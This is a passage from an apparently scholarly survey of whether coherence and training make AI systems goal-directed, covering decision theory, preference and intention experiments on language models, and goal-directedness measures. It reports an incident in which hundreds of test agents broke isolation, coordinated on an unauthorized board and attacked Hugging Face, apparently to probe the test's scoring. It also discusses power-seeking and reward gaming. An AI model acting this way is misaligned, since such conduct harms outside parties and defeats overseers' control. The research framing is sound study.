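Reading the academic work earlier would have shortened part of this dispute. Aumann had questioned completeness 45 years before Omohundro's 2007 paper left it out, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lists it as an axiom. The small-improvement argument and Broome's story of Abraham were also in print by then. Together they cover the difference between a preferential gap and indifference, the structure of the money pump, and the question of whether an earlier choice should limit a later one. Thornley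 brought most of this to the forum in a single post. But the older work didn't show how to train a machine to have preferential gaps, or prove that such a machine could avoid loss in every series of choices. Petersen, Thornley and their colleagues produced the method and the proof from late 2023 on, after forum critics had asked for a concrete agent.

Wentworth and Lorell's prediction that capable agents will complete their own preferences is still disputed. If they are right, an agent trained to have no preference about when it is shut down might acquire one as it gets better at planning. The grid-world experiments can't test this, because the agents in them cannot make commitments or rewrite their own preferences.

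## Whether training makes AI systems coherent

Shah's objection is compatible with a weaker claim. Even if coherence doesn't prove that a system has goals, training and competition might push AI systems towards coherence, and more coherent systems might pursue goals more effectively. This claim is about cause and effect, so a hypothetical counterexample can't refute it. The twitching robot shows that a system can be coherent without having goals, but forecasters need to know how often training would produce such a system.

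### Grace's argument

Grace defended a claim of this kind in March 2021. She thought Shah was wrong to treat the question as one of logical implication. If every behavior is compatible with maximizing some utility function, coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, but it may still make some much more likely than others.

She also argued that a system can look coherent when it isn't. In her example, an assistant program negotiates a gym membership for a customer. It offers to pay $5 a week, then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The customer now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes that justified the upgrade. Suppose the program wants to get the customer a good membership and save her money, but weighs these two goals differently each time it compares them. It is then wasting money by its own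 standards, even though an observer could make up a utility function that favors exactly this series of deals.

Her argument has roughly five steps:

1. Whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, as well as on its behavior.
2. If its preferences conflict, there is an incentive to make them more consistent. The system may change itself, its makers may change it, or more coherent systems may outcompete it.
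3. A system that changes in this way usually ends up wanting much the same things as before, with less conflict.
4. Less conflict means less waste, so the system has more effect on the world in whatever direction it is pushing.
5. Greater coherence therefore tends to make a system more goal-directed, and seldom turns it into something like the twitching robot.

To support the first step, Grace compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple agrees. For the third step, she imagined a creature that is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. She expected it to settle on a fixed exchange rate, such as twelve blue balls for one red, and thought it much less likely to start wanting a particular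 sequence of red and blue balls, or a ride on a dolphin. The fourth step is like two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places. They travel less far in either direction than one of them would alone.

The third step is easier to accept for the balls than for the preferences in a money pump. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences. Its favorite drink will then be tea, coffee or cocoa, depending on which preference it reverses, and all three results are equally close to its original preferences. So someone who knew the agent would become coherent could predict that it would stop paying for trades that lead back to the drink it started with, but not which drink it would pursue. Grace accepted that the right way to correct incoherent preferences may not be well defined,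 and she wasn't sure that a truly incoherent creature should want to correct them.

She also said nobody knew how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans coherent, as their answers to the Allais problem show. But computers have sometimes managed within decades what took evolution far longer, so the human record may be a poor guide to AI.

### Weak goals and strong goals

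Shah replied that Grace had misread his target, which was the argument from intelligence alone. He said the argument from coherence works if you assume that an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumes goal-directedness from the start. He also doubted that the assumption was safe to make, since a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

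Grace answered by distinguishing two degrees of having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something at least some of the time. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She then restated the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals. The second is that anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer, and so to strongly have goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent machines will strongly have goals. She suggested that Shah was disputing only the first premise, and he agreed. Both thought the pressure to become an expected utility maximizer probably disappears in a system with no goals at all, and neither knew how quickly it grows as a system acquires goals.

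AI Impacts adopted this position in the summary it published two weeks later, describing a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence in systems that already have a minimal level of goal-directedness. Shah didn't think his argument should greatly change anyone's estimate of how likely people were to build goal-directed AI.

Part of the disagreement came from Shah's title, which was originally "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior". Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that in everyday English "imply" often means "make more likely", and Grace had been arguing about what coherence makes more likely. He suggested "entail", which the title now uses instead.

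Ngo complained instead that he didn't know what it means for a real system to be an expected utility maximizer, and he doubted that anyone else did. Grace had appealed to preferences inside the system, but she described a preference as something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thought this still defined preferences by behavior, and so was still open to Shah's objection.

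Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game. Players can prove theorems about health points, such as that more is always better, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that if someone proved that the best way to sort injured patients was to give each a number of health points, this would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that the number might help with sorting patients, but argued that an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would understand livers worse, because the concept doesn't apply to cells and tissues. In his view, people who design AI by thinking about utilities make a similar mistake.

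Ngo's objection makes the claim that pressure exists hard to test, because a researcher who can't identify a system's preferences can't tell whether they have become more consistent or the behavior has merely changed. But the objection doesn't refute the claim. The couple in the second car have a real conflict, although nobody can assign utilities to them as a pair. Another commenter doubted that goal-directedness runs along a single scale from weak to strong. People usually pursue several goals at once without maximizing any of them, and the most single-minded human behavior, such as addiction, has not become typical of humans.

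### Axioms as norms and as descriptions

Philosophers of decision theory had separated several uses of the axioms that participants in this exchange conflate. In "Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory" (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg distinguished a descriptive use of representation theorems, to establish what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are, from a normative use, to show that a rational agent should have probabilistic beliefs and maximize expected utility. They argued that the theorems can do neither.

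The descriptive use fails for human beings because they break the axioms. The theorem assigns utilities only to agents who satisfy its conditions, yet people who give the popular answers to the Allais problem still have beliefs and desires. Even for an agent who satisfies all the axioms, the theorem shows only that a certain description fits, and the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that other descriptions fit as well. Suppose an agent's degrees of belief appear to be probabilities, p, running from 0 to 1. We can instead give her degrees of belief b = 9p + 1, which run from 1 to 10. If she thinks rain and no rain equally likely, each has a b of 5.5. These add up to 11 rather than 1, so they aren't probabilities. But if she weights each utility by (b − 1)/9, which equals p, she makes exactly the same choices. Her choices therefore can't show which kind of belief she has, or whether anything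 in her head corresponds to either.

The normative use has a different gap. The fact that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility doesn't imply that she should aim to maximize it. It would also take a further argument to show why she should satisfy the axioms.

These distinctions bear on Grace's second step, which contains three causal claims. Only the first requires the system itself to notice that its preferences conflict and treat this as a reason to change. A company can retrain a wasteful assistant, and wasteful assistants can lose customers, whether or not the axioms are norms of rationality. Moreover, the company would be removing conflicts between the assistant's preferences and the company's own. An assistant that consistently pays $15 for red balls on Tuesdays and $10 on other days isn't incoherent, but an owner who values all red balls at $13 has good reason to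 change it.

There was some evidence about the first claim. When Leonard Savage first met the Allais problem, he gave the popular answers. He then wrote out the gambles ticket by ticket, saw that he had broken his own axiom, and changed one of his answers. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those whose choices had broken it kept their choices. A forum writer who knew this work in 2021 would have had good reason to doubt that an intelligent agent will reform its preferences just because someone has shown it that they conflict. But the work could not show how training affects a neural network.

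### The 2026 exchange

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described its investigation in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

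Yudkowsky cited this intrusion in a comment under Shah's post later that year. He began with a money pump, in which an agent trades apples, bananas and cherries in circles. Reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so it would penalize such an agent. Evolution penalizes animals for similar behavior, which is why they mostly behave as if they rank what they want. Yudkowsky argued that training would also eliminate preferences over histories, which an objector could appeal to. He wrote that this was why the agents managed to break into Hugging Face, and that arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have left them too incoherent to do it.

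One commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. Shah's point was that you need both, because an agent might want something unrelated to outcomes, such as to avoid all planning and act at random. On this view, Yudkowsky had given a good argument for the first part, since companies do train their systems on results, but that was the premise Shah had said was missing. The commenter strongly expected powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes. But there was no proof that it must, and the commenter thought this left an important opening for people trying to make AI safe.

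Others again disputed the post's title. One thought it was false and had misled many people, although the post made a valid point. Another defended the title because "coherent" in the usual arguments means doing well by your own preferences, whatever they are. If it instead means being effective at bringing about future outcomes, coherence does lead to goal-directed behavior, but mostly by definition.

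Yudkowsky's argument and Shah's are compatible, but in practice they differ over how much we can infer about what a system cares about from its training on results. A penalty for trading in circles should remove the circular trades, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the fruit from one that learned habits which happened to get fruit during training, since both earn the same reward. The same was true of the rats that learned to press a lever for food. The intrusion is better evidence than the reward alone, because the agents took steps that their makers had tried to prevent, in circumstances unlike an ordinary test. Habits would have to be very flexible to explain that. Still, it was a single incident, about 500 of the agents did not take part, and those that did may have cared about nothing beyond their test.

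### How much depends on what training rewards

The second part of the argument, from caring about outcomes to seeking power, also has a probabilistic version. The AI researcher Alex Turner studied what the best policies look like when an agent's rewards are drawn at random. Suppose a robot at a fork can reach one room by turning left or any of three by turning right. If each of the four rooms has an independent random value from the same distribution, the best one is on the right three times out of four. So for most sets of values, the best policy begins by turning right, where there are more options. Turner proved much more general results of this kind for agents that care enough about the distant future. The twitching robot isn't a counterexample, because few reward functions make twitching the best thing to do. But engineers don't pick rewards at random, and Turner acknowledged that someone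 could object to the results for that reason.

A LessWrong post of May 2026 argued that decision theory doesn't prove that useful, strong AI will doom us all, and that engineers can train agents to have preferences about their actions as well as the results. Suppose one trading program maximizes only profit. A second program could copy the first one's legal trades and make no trade when the first would break the law. The second program also maximizes a utility function, and nobody can exploit it. The post roughly estimated that a company could build such a program at about double the cost, by training the first kind and then training another to imitate it within limits.

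The post also gave reasons why companies might train for outcomes anyway. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of the day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. As agents become more capable, people will find it harder to judge whether an action was honest, and a company in a race may not want to pay the extra cost. MONA, an existing training method, is meant to avoid part of the problem by rewarding an agent for the immediate result of each step plus an overseer's judgment of that step, so the agent gains nothing from a long scheme to manipulate its reward.

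Another of the post's examples is a chess program that considers only legal moves and plays far better than any person without ever trying to hack its opponent. But in an earlier discussion under Shah's post, a commenter had described how such a program might come to interfere with other software. If searching very widely early in the game used up the computer's memory, the operating system might shut down other programs to free some, and the chess program could then search further and win more often. Training would reinforce the wide search, although the program would have no information about other programs. Nobody had reported a chess program doing this, but the case shows that limits on a system's goals don't necessarily limit its effects.

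### Preferences in language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money, and repeatedly made each model choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

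P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For instance, GPT-4o valued people's lives differently according to their nationality.

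Shah's construction doesn't make these results trivial. The same sentence counts as the same outcome whatever alternative it is paired with, so a model could easily have failed. But the results concern what models say when asked to choose. As with the similar test Dreier proposed for people, the answers may not match what the agent does. A model trained on a great deal of human writing could rank $5,000 above $50 every time without ever trying to get money for anyone.

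Forcing a choice also hides the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. A model gets equal means for two outcomes if it picks each half the time or always picks whichever comes first. The only way to reveal a gap would be to improve one outcome slightly, as with the Fabergé egg, and see whether the model then prefers it. So high consistency in this experiment is not good evidence that training has given a model complete preferences.

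Economists also test coherence with choices about how to spend a budget. Suppose someone has $100. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, she buys 20 apples and 40 bananas. When the prices are swapped, she buys 40 apples and 20 bananas. Each time, she could have had the other bundle for $80, so each purchase suggests that she prefers the bundle she bought. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both choices. In "The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT" (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 many budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others, and its choices were inconsistent in this way less often than those of human participants. It became less consistent when the researchers expressed the same prices differently. That would be odd if its choices came from stable preferences about food or money, though GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

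### Consistent errors and scattered ones

"The Hot Mess of AI" (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, measured a different kind of coherence. They ran models many times on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. In the simplest case,

mean squared error = bias² + variance

and incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an error of 9, but its average answer is right, so its incoherence is 1.

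Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

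This bears on Grace's distinction, because a system that strongly has goals should pursue them consistently. If the pattern continued, the pressure towards coherence might be weakest on hard tasks. However, incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so a model can become more reliable and still count as less coherent. If a better model reduces bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 2, its total error falls from 16 to 3, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

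A low score also doesn't show that a system has goals. A robot that twitches the same way every time has no variance. And a system with a high score can still be dangerous. The Hugging Face incident gives a rough illustration if each of its 1,200 agents is treated as a separate run, marked 0 if it stayed out of the attack and 1 if it joined. The right answer is 0, but 700 agents joined. The mean squared error is then about 0.58, of which 0.34 is bias and 0.24 is variance, so the incoherence is about 42%. The agents weren't really separate runs, since they were messaging each other, but their disagreement over whether to join didn't stop the attack.

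None of these experiments directly tests whether a model has preferences over outcomes. The experiments with rats suggest a better design, in which researchers train a system to get some result, make the result worthless to it, and see whether it stops. With an AI system, they would first have to know what the result was worth to it and how to change that. The philosophical work explains why consistent choices are not enough to show such preferences, and that explanation was already available in 2021. Only an experiment can show whether a particular way of training produces systems that would pass such a test.

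## Intention and goal-directedness defined and measured in AI systems

Someone who waters her garden to keep the plants alive has no reason to continue once it starts to rain. One can therefore test whether an agent intends an outcome by making it certain to happen anyway, rather than worthless as in the experiments with rats, and seeing whether the agent still has a reason to act. Since 2018, computer scientists have used this idea to define intention for AI systems. Others have measured goal-directedness without defining intention, by how well a goal predicts a system's behavior or how much of its ability the system uses to reach a goal.

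### A delivery robot and a vase

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe the world by variables and by equations for how these depend on one another and on what the agent does. The agent has probabilities and utilities, and it maximizes expected utility. Suppose it does a when it could have done a′. It intends to affect a variable O if

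EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O set to the value it has under a)

In other words, if O would turn out the same way whatever the agent did, the agent would do at least as well with a′. O can also be a group of variables, as long as no smaller part of the group meets the condition.

Suppose a delivery robot can stay in its bay or carry a parcel down a hallway, where it will knock over a vase. The robot assigns a value of 10 to a delivered parcel, −1 to the trip and −2 to a broken vase. Going is therefore worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and staying is worth 0. To find out whether the robot intends an effect, we work out what staying would be worth if that effect were going to happen anyway.

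| What happens even if the robot stays | Value of staying | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The vase breaks | −2 | No |
| The parcel arrives | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 8 | Yes |

So the robot intends to deliver the parcel but not to break the vase. The two effects together also pass the test, but only because delivery is one of them, so the definition requires the smallest group that passes.

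This works even if the robot doesn't dislike the damage. If a broken vase were worth 0.5 to it, going would be worth 9.5, and staying would be worth 10 if the parcel were going to arrive anyway. The robot would still intend only the delivery, because it wouldn't welcome the damage enough to make a trip for it. If a broken vase were worth 2, going would be worth 11. Staying would be worth 10 if only the parcel were going to arrive anyway, 2 if only the vase were going to break, and 12 if both were going to happen, so the robot would intend both.

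The answer depends on which alternative we compare with the hallway. Suppose the robot could also take a longer route that avoids the vase but costs 4, which makes it worth 6. The parcel arrives by either route, so delivery can't be the robot's reason for preferring the hallway. But if the longer route cost only 1, it would be worth 9, so the robot intends to save energy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for this by making the set of alternatives part of their definition. This fits the way people use Anscombe's question "Why?", since "Why did it go?" and "Why did it go that way?" have different answers.

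Suppose the vase blocks a doorway. The robot can push through or drive up to the vase and stop. Pushing through is worth 7, as before, and stopping is worth −1. If the vase were going to break anyway, the doorway would be clear and driving up would also be worth 7. The robot therefore intends to break the vase, as a means to delivering the parcel. But the result changes if the model has separate variables for whether the vase breaks and whether it is out of the way. If the vase were going to break but still block the doorway, driving up would be worth −3. The robot would then intend to move the vase but not to break it.

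Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem in a well-known moral example, in which a woman diverts a runaway trolley onto a man because his body will stop it before it reaches five other people. She intends his death if the model treats his being hit and his dying as one variable, but intends only to hit him if the model treats them as two. They conclude that intention depends on the model. This is awkward if the definition is used to decide who is responsible for a harm, because the robot's owner could clear the robot by choosing the variables. The natural solution is to use the distinctions the robot itself makes, but that requires knowing what they are.

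### Intention in particular circumstances

An agent that intends to affect something usually wants a particular result. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient survives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count only the best result the agent considers possible as intended.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that the 2018 definition gives the wrong result for an algorithm that recommends addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't influence this, but it gets the best possible score when it happens. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where he falls asleep. Ward and colleagues instead consider each set of circumstances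 separately and ask whether the algorithm's choice made a difference in it. Under their definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch in the cases where he is awake and the videos keep him watching. They also prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision causes.

Another of their results lets an engineer rule out some intentions without knowing any utilities. She draws an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An agent can intend an outcome only if the arrows lead from its decision to the outcome and from there to something it values. If the vase affects nothing the robot values, for instance, the robot can't intend to break it. But arrows that connect in this way don't prove intention. The robot that lost 2 for a broken vase cared about the vase but did not intend to break it.

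Researchers usually cannot look up what a trained system believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioral version of the definition, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that responds optimally to every change in its environment and prefers the alternative when there is a tie. No real system meets these conditions, so how well the test works depends on how close a system comes to meeting them.

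### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. Before the coin was moved, the agent's behavior had fitted both goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, equally well, just as Larry's trip to the barber fitted both of his possible reasons. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed its route when the coin moved, and Ward and colleagues concluded that it did intend to get the coin.

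Strictly speaking, the experimenters should also have tested every combination of outcomes that includes getting the coin. This is infeasible, so the result shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that it had intended to get him medical help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and carried on when he mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying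 "monkey", it first tried to get him to say "monkey". These demonstrations used single conversations, so they don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

In the last example from Ward and colleagues, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test gives the strange result that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him how to make explosives, because it refused once he said he already knew. They suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognized this both times but given more weight to avoiding harm when he mentioned the explosive openly.

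Either way, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome, but it also told GPT-4 something about the situation and changed the text it was responding to. An experimenter can move a coin without telling the agent anything, but she can't guarantee an outcome to a language model in words without giving it new text. The ambulance example is open to the same doubt, since a model might have learned that aspirin advice often follows the mention of an ambulance. Experimenters could reduce this doubt by guaranteeing the outcome in many different wordings and adding control sentences that mention it without guaranteeing it.

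### Philosophical problems, old and new

The definition handles expected side effects better than Cohen and Levesque's logic did. Bratman's strategic bomber would still attack the factory if the children were going to die anyway, but would have no reason to attack if the factory were going to blow up by itself. He therefore intends to destroy the factory but not to kill the children, even if he never changes his mind about their deaths. Under the definition, the man playing two linked video games intends to hit each target in the circumstances where he hits it. He never intends to hit both, so he is not inconsistent. Bratman could object that this explains why the man played but not what he had planned.

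However, the definition can miss an agent's ends. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10, so studying has a net utility of 19. If she were going to get the grades anyway, she would also get the job, and not studying would have a utility of 20. If she were going to get only the job anyway, not studying would have a utility of 10. By the definition, then, she intends to get the grades but not the job, although the job may be half of her reason for studying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment at getting good grades. The same calculation applies to Ward and colleagues' definition, which also requires the smallest group that passes. A test that finds an AI system's means but misses its end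 could be misleading, because the system would often try other means to the same end.

The definition also doesn't fully capture Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. The robot that valued a broken vase at 2 automatically counted as acting for the sake of both delivery and damage. An ideal utility maximizer can't ignore a reason it has, because everything it values enters its calculation, but people can, and a trained neural network may well be able to. The behavioral version does a little better, because having a soda delivered to his house would not keep Larry at home if he was going only for the haircut.

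Deviant causal chains remain a problem when something goes wrong inside the agent. Ward and colleagues exclude outcomes the agent could not have foreseen, which rules out the case of the gunman whose shot stampedes the pigs. It does not rule out the case of Davidson's climber, who foresees what happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intentional action to have an alternative, and argue that the climber no longer had one when his hands loosened. This is the right result, but it assumes what needs explaining, namely that loosening one's hands out of nervousness is not a choice. Similarly, thinking about a forbidden word might make a language model more likely to print it, even though it had no aim of doing so.

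Ward and colleagues say less about commitment than Bratman did. They treat an agent as committed because it chooses a policy for all its later decisions at once, which Bratman's planners can't do.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's intentional stance. They measure how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

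MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and the sum is over its decisions D, each with n_D options. The policies π′ are predictions based on U. For each level of success an agent could have, one π′ is as random as possible while succeeding at that level. The measure uses whichever π′ best predicts the system, so a clumsy agent can still count as having a goal.

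In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average score is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. A 50% prediction scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0.

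A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure treats seeking and avoiding an outcome the same way. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score. They also prove that changing the units of utility doesn't change the score, and that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so ten choices like the mouse's could give up to 6.9. A high score may therefore just mean that we have watched the system for longer.

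If we don't know a system's goal, we can score the system against every utility function in a class and take the highest score. But for any fixed policy, Shah's construction gives a utility function that makes that policy the only optimal one. If the class includes the function for the twitching robot, the robot gets the maximum score. So the measure is useful only if we first limit which goals to consider, for example to those about where the cheese ends up. Like other tests based on prediction, it also can't distinguish between goals that have recommended the same behavior so far, such as the two CoinRun goals before someone moved the coin.

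### Whether models use the abilities they have

A poor score on such a measure might mean that a system is weak or that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

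Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, which are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm high. Random towers average 15 cm and the best is 17 cm. Given how accurately the model measures single blocks, its towers should average 16.8 cm, but they average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random towers divided by the gain its accuracy should allow, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly but does as well as its measurements allow scores 1.

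The researchers used three, four or five simulated blocks, and each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 is typically off by 0.2 cm. The models had the information that repeated measurements would help. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers while 20% of actions went wrong and Wikipedia extracts sometimes interrupted, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers tested the abilities separately and used 10,000 simulations to estimate how well each model could do by combining them.

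They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each version of each task. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Even the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on two tasks, though the difference was too small to be certain. Often the models measured the blocks too few times. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to the reasoning models that have since become standard.

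Unlike Shah's construction, these tests don't let a model score well just because some utility function fits its behavior. But a model may score low because it is careless, cares about something else, lacks the separate ability to combine its other abilities, or is saving effort. Stopping early earns no credit, so Bratman's robot Rosie would lose points for refusing to compare two similar spare parts. And because the goal comes from the prompt, the tests can't find goals that a model acquired in training and that nobody gave it. Everitt and colleagues don't treat a higher score as always better, since an agent meant to make money should not commit fraud to do so.

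Researchers are also beginning to study models' internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with probes, small programs trained to read information from that activity. Researchers use the probes to look for the agent's beliefs about its environment and its plans for several steps ahead, so they can judge its actions by what it seems to believe. A similar method might show whether GPT-4 had recognized the instructions for making explosives before the user mentioned them.

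### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. We can make any goal more specific by adding a condition, and the more specific goal will often fit the same behavior, so an observer has to decide which goals to consider before measuring anything.

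They also think the models are too simple, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the rest of the world as having no goals. But if two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

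They argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goal, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They add that a goal can lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse is looking for cheese but represents only something yellow. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and they recommend studying how systems behave in realistic simulations instead.

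The experiment is weak evidence for this. Sorting points into two groups isn't goal-directed on most definitions, and researchers who probe language models usually look at their activity while they run, not at their weights. The argument about specific goals is better, but it shows less than the title suggests. The mouse's score of 0.19 depends on a choice of utility function and variables, but anyone who makes the same choice gets the same score. Speed also depends on what it is measured against, and measuring it is still useful. Experimenters can also distinguish between many of the competing goals by swapping the cheese for bread or delaying it by an hour. They will never rule out every refinement, but safety doesn't require that. It matters for safety whether an agent wants working code or just a passing test result, and an experimenter can check this by setting up a task where code can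 pass the test without working.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) gives a more general reply to views of this kind. He accepts Dennett's method but denies that a system is an agent simply because we can usefully treat it as one. He thinks that if we have to treat a system as an agent to explain it, this is *evidence* that it really is one. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains how things fall, but its usefulness to us isn't what makes it real.

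This reply works only if we need goals to explain the system, and Dennett's Martians would not need them. List answers that a lower-level description leaves something out. Even someone who knew the state of every neuron in a voter's brain would explain the voter's raised arm by the intention to vote yes, because the voter would also have raised it in many slightly different brain states. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice, so they and List disagree mainly about what the measures show. Even if List is right that the goals are real, researchers still have to find out which goal a system has.

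### Current philosophical criteria for artificial agents

List argues that an AI system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must act on states like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. The test for the third condition is whether the system would have acted otherwise without the state, and would still have acted the same way with the state in similar circumstances. The formal definitions of intention already assume the first two conditions, because they give the agent beliefs, utilities and at least two possible actions. But they vary the outcome, whereas List varies the agent's internal state. His test might help with the nervous climber, who would not always let go in similar circumstances even with the same beliefs and desires.

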